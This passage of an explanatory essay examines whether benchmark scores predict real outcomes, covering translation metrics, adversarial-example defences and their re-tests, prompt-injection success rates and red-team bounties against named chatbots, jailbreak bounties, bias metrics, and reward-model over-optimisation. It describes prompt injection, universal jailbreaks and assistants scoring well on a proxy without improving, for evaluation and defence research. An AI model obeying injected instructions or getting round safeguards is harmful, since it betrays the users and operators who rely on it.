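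BLEU was also poor at detecting new kinds of failure. Some systems translated English into Serbian in the wrong script, and annotators scored these translations close to zero. Lavie and colleagues tested how well each metric identified such catastrophic translations, using the F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms. For Serbian, a second human annotator scored 86%, Claude 4 scored 73% and BLEU scored 18%. For Russian, even the second annotator scored only 13%, so the human ratings were an unreliable guide to the worst Russian translations.

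Small BLEU gains were still hard to interpret. A difference of 0.87 BLEU points was usually statistically significant, but it took 3.0 points to be 80% confident that people would also find a significant difference.

### Systems tuned on the metrics

Some systems in the 2025 contest used metrics as training targets, and others used them to choose between candidate translations. Both practices can lead to over-optimisation. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), the organisers' ranking by automatic metrics, warned that it might favour systems that used metrics to choose between candidates, and that the human ranking would replace it.

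To measure the effect, Lavie and colleagues repeated their analysis using only the systems unlikely to have been tuned on metrics, mostly general-purpose language models and public translation services. COMET-22's result rose from 0.709 to 0.770, level with BLEU's, which hardly changed. Developers had tuned most of the 2005 systems on BLEU, but few would do so now, which may be one reason BLEU still did well.

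Tuning probably explains only part of COMET-22's decline. With the tuned systems removed, it only tied with BLEU, and COMETKiwi still scored close to the level of a useless metric. Removing systems also changes the comparisons on which the metrics are judged. The control that is given only the translation gained 0.112 from the removal, more than any other metric, although it is an unlikely target for tuning. Like COMET-22, it was trained on WMT ratings, so tuning may have exploited a weakness that the two share. Alternatively, the remaining systems may have been easier to tell apart.

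GPT-4.1's result barely changed when the tuned systems were removed, but developers had had little time to tune systems on judges of that kind. They have since started to do so. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates several translations of each passage and has language models compare them in pairs to choose the best. Such judges have also become cheaper to run. *CompactQE* (Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues, 2026) found that open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters agreed with people about whole systems better than traditional neural metrics did. The organisers of the 2026 metrics task seem to have reached a similar conclusion, judging by the subtitle "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators", which Machine Translate's *WMT26* programme gives for their findings. As more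 developers use these models to select translations, the 2025 results will become a weaker guide to how well the models can judge the resulting systems.

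## Robust accuracy and red-team pass rates

Attackers look for a system's flaws on purpose, unlike developers who may exploit a metric's flaws by accident when they tune a translation system on it. The usual indicator of a system's security is the share of attacks it withstands. This is meant to predict how well the system will later withstand people who have studied it and can try new attacks. Researchers have relied on this indicator for image classifiers for about a decade, and developers now publish it for chatbots and AI agents.

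### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model misclassify it. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) require the altered image to be close to the original by some measure of distance and the classifier to give it a wrong label. Researchers commonly let each colour value of each pixel change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which they write as *ε* = 8/255, or 0.031. The two images look identical to a person.

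Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly whatever change an attacker makes within the limit. For a classifier *f* and *n* images *x*ᵢ with correct labels *y*ᵢ, it is

(1/*n*) × (number of images for which *f*(*x*ᵢ + *δ*) = *y*ᵢ for every *δ* whose entries all lie between −*ε* and *ε*).

Robust accuracy is practically impossible to calculate because it depends on every change allowed within the limit. Even a small CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, each with up to 17 settings inside that limit. Researchers instead run an attack, a program that searches for a harmful change, and count the images on which it fails. A better search might have succeeded on some of those images. As Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench*, the reported figure is therefore only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a weak attack makes it too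 high.

### What happened when others tested the defences

Athalye and colleagues re-tested nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference. Each paper had argued that its defence would hold up even if the attacker had full access to the classifier. The researchers defeated six completely and one partly while keeping to the limits each paper had set.

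The two that held up were both forms of adversarial training, which means training a classifier on adversarial examples until it labels them correctly. In symbols, the developer looks for the weights *θ* that minimise

E[ max ℓ(*x* + *δ*, *y*; *θ*) ],

where ℓ is the classifier's error, the maximum runs over all permitted changes *δ*, and E is the average over the training images. The better known of the two kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the limit of 0.031, far below the 95% that an ordinary network reaches on unaltered images.

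One remedy was to require adaptive attacks, which testers design for the particular defence. The share of defence papers that included one rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To see whether this had solved the problem, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues tested 13 published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). They chose the defences to cover a range of ideas, without knowing how each would do, and circumvented all of them. Most added no robustness. The table shows some results from both studies, with limits and images that differ between rows.

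| Defence | Re-test | Accuracy under attack, as published | Accuracy on re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| New encoding of pixel colours, plus adversarial training | 2018 | 80% | 30% |
| Altering images before classifying them | 2018 | over 60% | 0% |
| "Purifying" images with a generative model | 2018 | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | 2018 | 32.8% | 0% |
| Several networks combined by an error-correcting code | 2020 | 57% | under 5% |
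| Blending each image with others | 2020 | about 57% | 43.9% |
| Keeping only the strongest signals in each layer, plus adversarial training | 2020 | 50% | 0.16% |
| Several networks trained to differ from one another | 2020 | 48.4% | 0% |

The published scores gave the wrong ranking of defences as well as the wrong levels of robustness. The new colour encoding combined with adversarial training had scored 80%, but on re-test the combination did worse than adversarial training alone. Anyone who relied on the published score would have weakened their classifier by adding the encoding. The blending method did no harm, but it added only about one point to its underlying network's 42.5% accuracy, not the 15 that the paper implied.

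### Why the scores were too high

A defence can raise its score by making the classifier more robust or by keeping the attack from finding images that still fool it, and the score doesn't show which happened. Most attacks follow the gradient, which shows how the classifier's error would change if each pixel changed slightly. Seven of the nine defences from 2018 hid or scrambled the gradient, for example by rounding values or adding randomness. These attacks no longer had a useful direction to follow, but the images that fooled the classifier still existed, and Athalye and colleagues found them by estimating the gradient in other ways.

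The last row of the table shows how much the score could depend on the attack. Tramèr and colleagues left the networks unchanged and used the same kind of attack as the original paper, but with larger steps, which reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%. Running the attack for longer reduced it to 10%, repeating the attack reduced it to 7%, and adding a different kind of attack reduced it to zero.

Tramèr and colleagues used only well-known tools, and they blame the original results on how researchers had applied them. Many papers reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without considering how to adapt it to the new one. Incentives probably made matters worse, since someone who tries many designs and keeps the highest score will tend to keep designs that confuse the attack. A defence paper also has to show that no attack works, which is harder than finding one that does. Carlini, Athalye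 and colleagues (2019) wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that others quickly showed most defence papers to be incorrect.

Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of a misleading score. One is that an attacker with less information does better than one with more. Images designed to fool a different network had cut the colour-encoding defence's accuracy to 67%, while an attack with full access had left it at 80%. That difference should have alerted the defence's designers. Other researchers then began to use the checklist as an indicator itself, treating the absence of all five signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) showed in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the checklist misses some cases.

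### Standard attacks and proofs

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, replaced each paper's own choice of attack with a standard set of four, and counts an image as robust only if all four fail to break it. The organisers run the tests themselves and publish any lower result that someone else obtains. For the top three CIFAR-10 entries in the published version, the lowest accuracy under any other attack was at most 0.06 points below the standard result. The entries' developers supplied those extra results, but the agreement is still far closer than any in the table above.

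This reliability came partly from excluding the classifiers that are hardest to evaluate. RobustBench leaves out those with zero gradients, random components or an optimisation step at the time of use, because standard attacks often fail on them even when they aren't robust. One eligible network still had a published accuracy of 52.4%, but only 18.5% under the standard attacks and 7.4% under a simple adaptive attack. Croce and colleagues responded by adding an automatic warning for such results. Tramèr and colleagues doubt that any fixed procedure could be enough, since no single strategy would have defeated all 13 defences they examined.

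Certified methods prove for some images that no change within the limit can alter the label. This gives a lower bound on robust accuracy that no future attack within the limit can overturn. If an attack fails on 60% of the images and proofs cover 40%, robust accuracy is between 40% and 60%. However, certified figures are often far below the true value, especially when developers did not train the classifier with certification in mind, and RobustBench leaves them out for that reason. The proofs also don't cover other kinds of change, such as placing a patch over part of the picture.

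### Whether robust accuracy helped with anything else

Few people who use an image classifier face an attacker who changes every pixel by at most 8 steps, so Croce and colleagues compared dozens of robust models on other tasks. Models with higher robust accuracy did better on blurred, noisy and newly collected images. But they often had higher ordinary accuracy too, which would produce much of the same pattern, so the comparison is weak evidence of what robustness added. The clearest gains were on artificial corruptions such as blur, and Taori and colleagues had found that resistance to those barely carried over to natural changes in the images.

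Robust models also had drawbacks. A classifier's stated confidence should match how often it is right, but before any correction the average mismatch was 21% for the robust models and 4% for an ordinary one. Many robust models were worse at noticing that an image belonged to none of their classes. They were also less accurate on ordinary images, and *VanillaBench* (2026) finds that recent models have narrowed this gap but not closed it. For most users of image classifiers, then, a better robustness score was at best weak evidence of a better product.

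### Fixed attack sets for language models

Language models have no equivalent of the 8-step limit, because an attacker can write anything. Testers instead report an attack success rate, which is either the share of attempts that work or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt works. Most recent data concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads.

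Attack success rates can rise sharply with the number of attempts. In a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the rate after *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, or 38% after ten and 99% after 100. The measured rates are lower, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. A single-attempt rate is therefore a poor guide to how often a persistent attacker will succeed.

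The success rate also depends on the choice of attacks. In the public competition described earlier, it was only 0.5% against the same model. A competition's rate counts every failed attempt, while Gray Swan's benchmark used attacks it considered very strong.

Attack success also varies with the surface, the kind of software through which the agent works. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in one coding test. When it operated a graphical interface instead, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th. A developer that publishes one figure for one surface omits most of this variation. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a score of 0.963 against known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. Its predecessor had scored 0.998, so the share of successful attacks rose from 0.2% to 3.7%.

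### Benchmark scores and bounty results

Anthropic calls relying on fixed sets of attacks a common pitfall, citing a 2025 paper in which Nasr and colleagues got past many defences with stronger adaptive attacks. It therefore added a week-long bounty for the release of Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026, in which Gray Swan paid expert testers for successful prompt injections against several models, whose names it kept hidden.

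This allowed a direct comparison with the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which Gray Swan built with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) from attacks that had worked on several earlier models. After 100 attempts, the benchmark rate was 6.0% for Opus 4.7, 9.6% for Opus 4.8 and 15.9% for Sonnet 4.6. The three models ranked in the same order in the bounty. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since three models can be ranked in only six ways.

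A second bounty followed in June 2026, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 gives its results. By then Gray Swan had a newer benchmark of 1,130 attacks from that public competition. Schneier (2026) quotes several models' scores on it in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. The table combines the two sources. The benchmark column shows how often at least one of 15 attempts succeeded, and the other columns show the share of all attempts that succeeded. The Claude models had no additional safeguards in these tests and reasoned at length before acting.

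| Model | Newer benchmark | Bounty, June 2026 | Automated attacker, coding | Automated attacker, computer use | Professional attacks, browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | not included | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 0.19% | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.19% | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% | 3.08% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

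A better benchmark score went with fewer successful attacks in the bounty. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 were nearly level on the benchmark and tied in the bounty, and GPT-5.5 was well behind on both. But the benchmark understated the gap. GPT-5.5's attack success rate was about four times that of Opus 4.8 on the benchmark and 16 times in the bounty, even though GPT-5.5 ran in its commercial configuration, which may have included extra protection.

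Some of this agreement may arise because Gray Swan organised both the benchmark and the bounty, and both covered coding, computer use and the use of other software tools. Published results on both exist for only a few models, most of them from one company. The model with the best benchmark score in the table, Mythos 5, has no bounty result because Anthropic had withdrawn the model after a US export-control directive.

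The browser column is much less reassuring. Anthropic had reported that Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark, but almost a third of the browser attacks succeeded against it. Sonnet 5 did about twice as badly on the benchmark, yet its rate of successful browser attacks was 32 times lower. The benchmark would have misled a company that was choosing a model for browsing and relying on the model's own resistance. The bounty could not distinguish Opus 4.8 from Sonnet 5, but in coding the automated attacker succeeded 23 times as often against Opus 4.8.

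### How attack sets go out of date

Opus 4.8 also provides the closest parallel to the 2018 re-tests. Attacks in Anthropic's earlier browser test almost never succeeded against it. Anthropic then had professional testers look for new attacks on the same model, using more complex web pages. These succeeded in 31.5% of attempts, and at least one of ten attempts worked in 62.8% of scenarios. In coding, Gray Swan's automated attacker at first found nothing that worked against Anthropic's latest models. After further training against older models, it broke Opus 4.8 at least once in 57.5% of scenarios when given 200 attempts at each.

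The new browser test will age in the same way. The testers developed their attacks against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic cautions that these may miss weaknesses specific to later models. Sonnet 5's rate of 0.93% may therefore mean that it resists attacks in general, or only that it resists attacks developed against an older model. The same doubt applies to Claude Opus 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a rate of zero for that model across 129 browser scenarios, apparently the same set. To settle the matter, skilled people would need to spend time attacking Opus 5 itself.

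A finished product also has safeguards, such as detectors for injected instructions. With Anthropic's newer browser safeguards, the attack success rate fell from 29.7% to zero for Mythos 5 and from 31.5% to 0.08% for Opus 4.8. The scores without safeguards had greatly overstated how often these attacks would succeed against customers. However, the attacks predate the safeguards, so the testers had no chance to adapt the attacks to them.

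Bounty results are also an imperfect stand-in for real attacks. Each tester could submit only one successful attack per scenario and model but any number of failures, which lowers the success rate, whereas a real attacker will reuse an attack that works. On the other hand, testers could practise on the exact scenarios that counted, and Anthropic points out that real attackers usually can't see the system they are targeting and risk detection with every attempt. A bounty rate of 0.19% is useful for comparing models in the same round, but criminals may succeed more or less often than that.

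### Hours of expert effort

Once attack success rates approach zero, they no longer distinguish well between systems. Some testers instead report how long experts needed to break a system, or how long they tried without success. This time more closely reflects the resources an attacker needs, and it can keep rising after the pass rate reaches 100%.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is a recent example. According to SecurityWeek, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on a bounty for its safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a method of bypassing the safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests. This result sets only a fairly loose limit on how easy such jailbreaks are to find. If testers found them at random, at an average of one every 330 hours, there would still be about a 5% chance of finding none in 1,000 hours. At that rate, 10,000 members of the public who each spent an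 hour trying after release would find about 30.

The calculation also treats all hours as equal. An expert who knows the system may achieve more in an afternoon than a hundred beginners would, and better tools can quickly make an old estimate worthless. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Hours to a break are most useful when the same team, with the same tools, compares two versions of a system. They are less reliable as a forecast of how long the public will need because, like pass rates, they depend on the attackers as much as on the defence.

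Events after the release of Fable 5 provide only a partial check. A researcher claimed to have broken its safeguards and published examples. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. The company also reviewed recent use of the model and found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce truly dangerous material. This fits the result of the 1,000 hours, but it comes from the developer's own records, and such a review can miss misuse that looks like ordinary work.

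## Bias scores of language models and bias in the systems built on them

Translation researchers compared BLEU with human judgements every year, but researchers who studied bias in language software spent several years lowering a bias score before anyone systematically checked whether it tracked how the software treated people. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* that they knew of no earlier study confirming that it did.

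The score measures bias in word embeddings. An embedding gives each word a vector, a list of numbers that a program learns from large amounts of text. Words used in similar contexts get similar vectors, so if the text mentions salaries with men more often than with women, the vector for "salary" will be closer to the one for "he" than to the one for "she". Developers feed these vectors into other programs, such as hate speech filters.

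### How an association test works

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) in 2017. It compares two sets of target words, such as career and family words, with two sets of attribute words, such as male and female words. For each target word *w*, it calculates

*s*(*w*) = (average cosine between *w* and the male words) − (average cosine between *w* and the female words).

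The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The bias score is the average *s* of the career words minus the average *s* of the family words, divided by the standard deviation of *s* over all the target words. Here is an invented example with one male and one female word.

| Target word | Cosine with "he" | Cosine with "she" | *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| office | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
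| salary | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| home | 0.30 | 0.36 | −0.06 |
| children | 0.28 | 0.38 | −0.10 |

The career words average 0.08 and the family words −0.08. The difference of 0.16, divided by a standard deviation of 0.082, gives a score of 1.9, close to the maximum of 2. A score of zero would mean that career words were no closer to "he" than family words were.

Caliskan and colleagues designed WEAT to show that embeddings contain associations that psychologists had found in people. Others then used it to predict bias in applications, a change that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues call "a somewhat muddy logical journey". Many applications can share one embedding, so correcting the embedding looked like a way to make all of them fairer. A survey found that a third of papers on bias in language processing were about embeddings, and Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues counted 34 papers since January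 2020 that used WEAT or its version for sentences.

### The first systematic check

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared WEAT scores with bias in two applications, across hundreds of trained models. The first works out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", "he" refers to the physician, and a biased program makes more mistakes when the sentence has "she" instead. The second detects hate speech, and a biased program may miss more abuse of one group than of another. They tested both applications in English, and hate speech detection in Spanish as well, with two common types of embedding, word2vec and fastText.

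The researchers made each embedding more or less biased on purpose, either by removing certain sentences from its training text or by moving the finished vectors. Then they checked whether the application's bias rose and fell with the embedding's WEAT score. They measured the application's bias as a gap between groups in precision (the share of its detections that are right) or in recall (the share of real cases it finds).

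In the pronoun task, WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with bias for word2vec and no significant correlation for fastText. In English hate speech detection, WEAT had no overall relationship with bias. Its correlation with the recall gap was positive when the researchers had moved the vectors and negative when they had changed the training text, so lowering WEAT by changing the text would tend to widen the gap. In Spanish, WEAT had no positive correlation with gender bias under any condition, and it correlated positively with bias against migrants only in one narrow set of conditions.

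Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues concluded that researchers should not use WEAT to measure progress in removing bias. But *Choose Your Lenses* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022) found that a third of the gender bias papers it reviewed reported only intrinsic metrics, which, like WEAT, measure a model's internal representations and not its behavior in an application.

### Studies that found a link

One objection is that the two sides of the comparison measured different biases. The standard WEAT lists cover career against family and mathematics or science against art, while the pronoun task is about occupations such as physician and secretary. Katô and Miyao (2024) repeated the comparison in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, using word lists taken from the application tests. The table gives the ranges of their rank correlations across both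 types of embedding and several measures of the gap.

| Word lists used in WEAT | Pronoun task | Hate speech, gender | Hate speech, race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −0.22 to 0.11 | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.17 to 0.08 |
| From the application test | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.23 to 0.24 |

Mismatched words therefore explain much of the failure in the pronoun task, but not in hate speech detection. Katô and Miyao suggest that a hateful word doesn't necessarily make a tweet hateful, so the vectors of single words leave out too much. The pronoun task is much closer to what WEAT measures, since both depend on how strongly a pronoun is linked to an occupation. The researchers also used these occupations and similar words to alter the embeddings, which makes agreement between WEAT and the task easier to obtain. But an embedding with a WEAT score of zero still produced a gap of about 0.1 in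 the pronoun program's accuracy, measured by F1.

Later language models are contextual, meaning a word's vector depends on the sentence around it. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2022) compared 19 of them, including versions of BERT and GPT-2. Correlations between two association scores and bias in toxicity detection, hate speech detection and generated text ranged from −0.58 to 0.73, and few were significantly positive. Matching the word lists to the subject of the outcome helped here too. Replacing pleasant and unpleasant words with toxic and non-toxic ones raised the average of the nine correlations with toxicity measures from 0.11 to 0.39. But the correlation with gender bias in the sentiment of generated text fell from −0.03 to −0.46.

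Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) report a much stronger link in *Bias after Prompting*. For each of 40 occupations, they measured how much more often a model chose that occupation when the pronoun was male than when it was female, first from the model's raw word probabilities and then with a multiple-choice prompt. The two measurements had a correlation of at least 0.94 across occupations in all four models, so the first was a very good guide to which occupations a given model would stereotype when prompted.

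The indicator was less useful for choosing between models. Llama 3 8B was the most biased of the four before prompting but only the third most biased after a prompt with a few worked examples. Across the four models, the rank correlation between the two averages is 0.4. Both measurements used the same sentences, so the outcome measure was similar to the indicator.

Intervening on the score is a more direct test of whether lowering it helps. In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) trained three small language models to give "women" and "men" similar probabilities in answers to questions such as who often has difficulty repaying a loan. For Llama-3.1, the probability of the stereotyped answer fell from 78% to 53%. They then trained each model to predict people's employment, income or credit risk, and compared the gender gaps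 with those of models trained only to make the predictions.

Twenty-three of the 27 gaps shrank. This is the best evidence that lowering a bias score can make applications fairer, but the benefits were mostly small. In the employment and income tasks, no gap changed by more than 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the credit task, one of Llama's gaps grew from 0.13 to 0.24. The size of the drop in the bias score was a poor predictor of the size of the benefit.

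### Short test prompts and realistic use

People use chatbots for so many purposes that there is no single application to test. Developers have often relied on short, artificial questions instead. Anthropic, for example, reported that Claude 2 improved on Claude 1 on BBQ, a benchmark in which a model chooses between people based on very little information about them.

*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) compared short "trick tests", such as completing phrases like "accountant is" or working out whom a pronoun refers to, with longer tasks that people might actually give a chatbot. For the longer tasks, seven models wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a certain job, profiles of imaginary product users, and exercises for people learning English. The study used the same three measures of gender bias for all the tasks, including how closely the characters'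 genders matched the stereotypes for their occupations.

Among the three sizes of Llama 2, the middle one was the least biased on all three short tests. It was the least biased in only two of the nine comparisons on realistic tasks, while picking a size at random would have found the least biased model in about three. Google's Flan-PaLM models showed a similar pattern. Results also differed among the realistic tasks, so a test based on bedtime stories would have been little help in choosing a model to write English exercises. The study covers few models and one kind of bias, and Lum and colleagues wrote the prompts themselves without a systematic review of what users ask.

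Newer benchmarks are designed to be closer to real use. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) criticises fixed answer choices and unnatural prompts, and offers a set of realistic, human-checked questions. Their realism should make the indicator more like the outcome, but it doesn't by itself establish that scores carry over from one use to another.

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight recent chatbots with Chilean surnames, some of which are associated with the upper class. In the association test, each model was given only a surname and divided 100 points among levels of social status. Every model gave elite surnames more high-status points than common ones, with differences from 6 points for GPT-5.4 Nano to 62 for Gemini 3.6 Flash. The models then rated invented candidates for university places, jobs,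 fellowships and legal aid, whose surnames changed while their qualifications stayed the same.

An elite surname changed the ratings by no more than a tenth of a standard deviation in five of the eight models, including Gemini. Across the models, the correlation between the association and its effect on decisions was 0.20, but with only eight models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. There was also very little favouritism to predict, which makes a low correlation likely even for a good indicator. The study provides much better evidence that a strong association can be harmless in decisions with clear qualifications than it does that association scores can't rank models.

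### Tuning against a toxicity score

Toxicity scores measure what a model writes, so they are closer to the outcome than WEAT is. They often come from Perspective API, a program trained on online comments to estimate how likely people are to find a text toxic. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) used such scores to reduce toxicity in a DeepMind language model. They removed high-scoring documents from its training text, filtered its outputs with a second toxicity classifier and steered it away from toxic wording as it wrote.

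The methods for reducing toxicity worked extremely well by the automatic measure. For 44% of harmless openings, the original model produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts. With the strictest filtering of both training text and outputs, this fell to 1%. Human raters agreed that the methods reduced toxicity, and their average scores fell along with the automatic ones.

Human raters disagreed with the toxicity score on most of the texts that still scored high after strong detoxification, considering them harmless. Many of the high-scoring texts mentioned identity groups. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the high-scoring texts from the model with the most heavily filtered training data. This is an early stage of over-optimisation, in which the indicator has helped but few of the problems it still flags are real. Welbl and colleagues could not tell whether lowering the score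 further would reduce toxicity or only make the side effects worse.

Those side effects were worse for some groups than for others. Toxicity classifiers tend to give higher scores to text that mentions minorities or is in African-American English, so filtering removes more of this text and the model learns less from it. With the strictest training filter, the model predicted ordinary web text only about as well as a model a third of its size. Its predictions worsened more for text about women than about men, for text about ethnic minorities than about European Americans, and for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in a dialect associated with white Americans.

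Welbl and colleagues measured this harm by prediction loss, which can understate it. The loss rises when a model gives real text a lower probability, but they proved that an output filter that accepts at least a share *ε* of a model's texts can raise the loss per token (a word or part of one) on a text of *n* tokens by at most −ln(*ε*)/*n*. If the filter accepts 10% of texts and each text has 100 tokens, the limit is 0.023, about 1% of the original model's loss. A filter could therefore block every text about female actors and barely affect the loss.

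### Diagnosis without prediction

Defenders of bias scores might argue that the scores are meant to show what a model has learned, whether or not an application uses it. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues accept a version of this, since they still recommend WEAT for studying bias in human texts. The surname results also fit the argument, because Gemini associated certain names with high status but barely used this association when it rated candidates.

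But WEAT can fail as a diagnosis too. Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg found in 2019 that several methods of removing bias from embeddings left most of it hidden in the vectors. Words that had been close neighbours stayed close, and Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues expect such methods to change WEAT scores without affecting applications. A low score after debiasing could therefore mean only that the bias had moved to where WEAT doesn't measure it. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) found that many other intrinsic scores were incompatible with one another, sometimes merely because they used different sentence templates.

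*How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov, 2022) reports better results with a probe, which measures how easily a small classifier can extract gender from a model's internal representations. In the pronoun task, the probe's score accounted for 82% of the variation in bias between versions of a model, compared with 25% for a contextual version of WEAT.

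The probe also detected bias that ordinary testing missed. The researchers trained a model to predict people's occupations from their biographies, using equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. They measured bias as the correlation between the model's gender gap in each occupation and the share of women in it. This correlation was 0.32, compared with 0.76 for a model trained on the original data, but the probe score had hardly improved. When the researchers retrained only the model's final layer on the original data, the correlation rose to 0.70. The probe score would therefore have been useful to a developer who planned to adapt the model for another purpose.

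This defence of diagnosis succeeds because the diagnosis led to a separate prediction, that the bias would return after retraining, and Orgad and colleagues tested it. A good probe score still did not guarantee fair decisions. The model with the best score, trained on biographies without names or gendered words, had a correlation of 0.70 before any retraining, almost as high as the untreated model's. The score also depended on the text used for the probe. When Orgad and Belinkov measured it on the pronoun sentences instead of the biographies, it accounted for only 2.5% of the variation in one measure of bias in predicting occupations.

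## Reward-model accuracy, user ratings and weak-to-strong scores

Bias scores usually describe a model that is already trained. Developers use other scores to decide how to train an assistant, so a misleading score can make the assistant worse. They choose between reward models by accuracy and between versions of a chatbot partly by users' ratings. Researchers studying how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves use a third score, performance gap recovered.

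### Training from human preferences

Developers first train a language model on examples of good replies. People then compare pairs of replies to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. It gives each reply a score *r*, and its predicted probability that people prefer reply A to reply B is

e^(*r*_A) / (e^(*r*_A) + e^(*r*_B)).

If a reward model gives response A a score of 2 and response B a score of 1, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit people's recorded choices as closely as possible.

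The simplest way to use the reward model is best-of-*n* sampling. The assistant writes *n* replies, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the assistant itself. An algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) has it write replies and then makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that training maximises

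average score − *λ* × KL.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the assistant's probabilities for different replies have moved from the starting model's, and *λ* sets how strongly training penalises that movement. Another method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the assistant directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

A reward model's accuracy is the share of pairs of replies in which it scores the preferred reply higher. Guessing gets 50%. Accuracy is quick to measure, whereas measuring the outcome requires training an assistant with the reward model and having people judge the assistant.

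### Over-optimisation

A reward model only approximates what people want, so an assistant can learn to score well without getting better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured when this happens. Buying enough human judgements would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and the researchers used most of these labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised an assistant against each proxy and tracked its score from the gold model.

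They measured the assistant's distance from the starting model as *d* = √KL. For best-of-*n* sampling, KL is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The gold score, which starts at zero, followed

*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*) for best-of-*n* sampling, and

*R* = *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*) for reinforcement learning.

Here *α* reflects how fast the true quality rises at first, and *β* reflects how strongly over-optimisation then lowers it. Both depend on the proxy and the method. The proxy's own score rose roughly in proportion to *d*. The table gives an example of best-of-*n* sampling with invented values: *α* = 1, *β* = 0.25 and a proxy score equal to *d*.

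| Replies to choose from | Distance *d* | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 150 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 3 | 0.75 |

Increasing the number of replies from 150 to 22,000 raises the proxy score by half and lowers the gold score by a quarter. A developer who saw only the proxy score would think the assistant was still improving, when it was no better than with six replies.

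Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 replies, and it then predicted the gold score for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller *β*, and more training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The researchers also found weak evidence that two proxies with the same error on unseen comparisons would withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size and training data. In their experiments, the KL penalty, which is the usual safeguard, worked like stopping training early and didn't improve the gold score that an assistant reached at a given distance.

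Random error in the proxy explains part of the pattern. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise. Picking the reply with the highest proxy score then partly selects for lucky noise. If both are normally distributed, each extra point of proxy score brings

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

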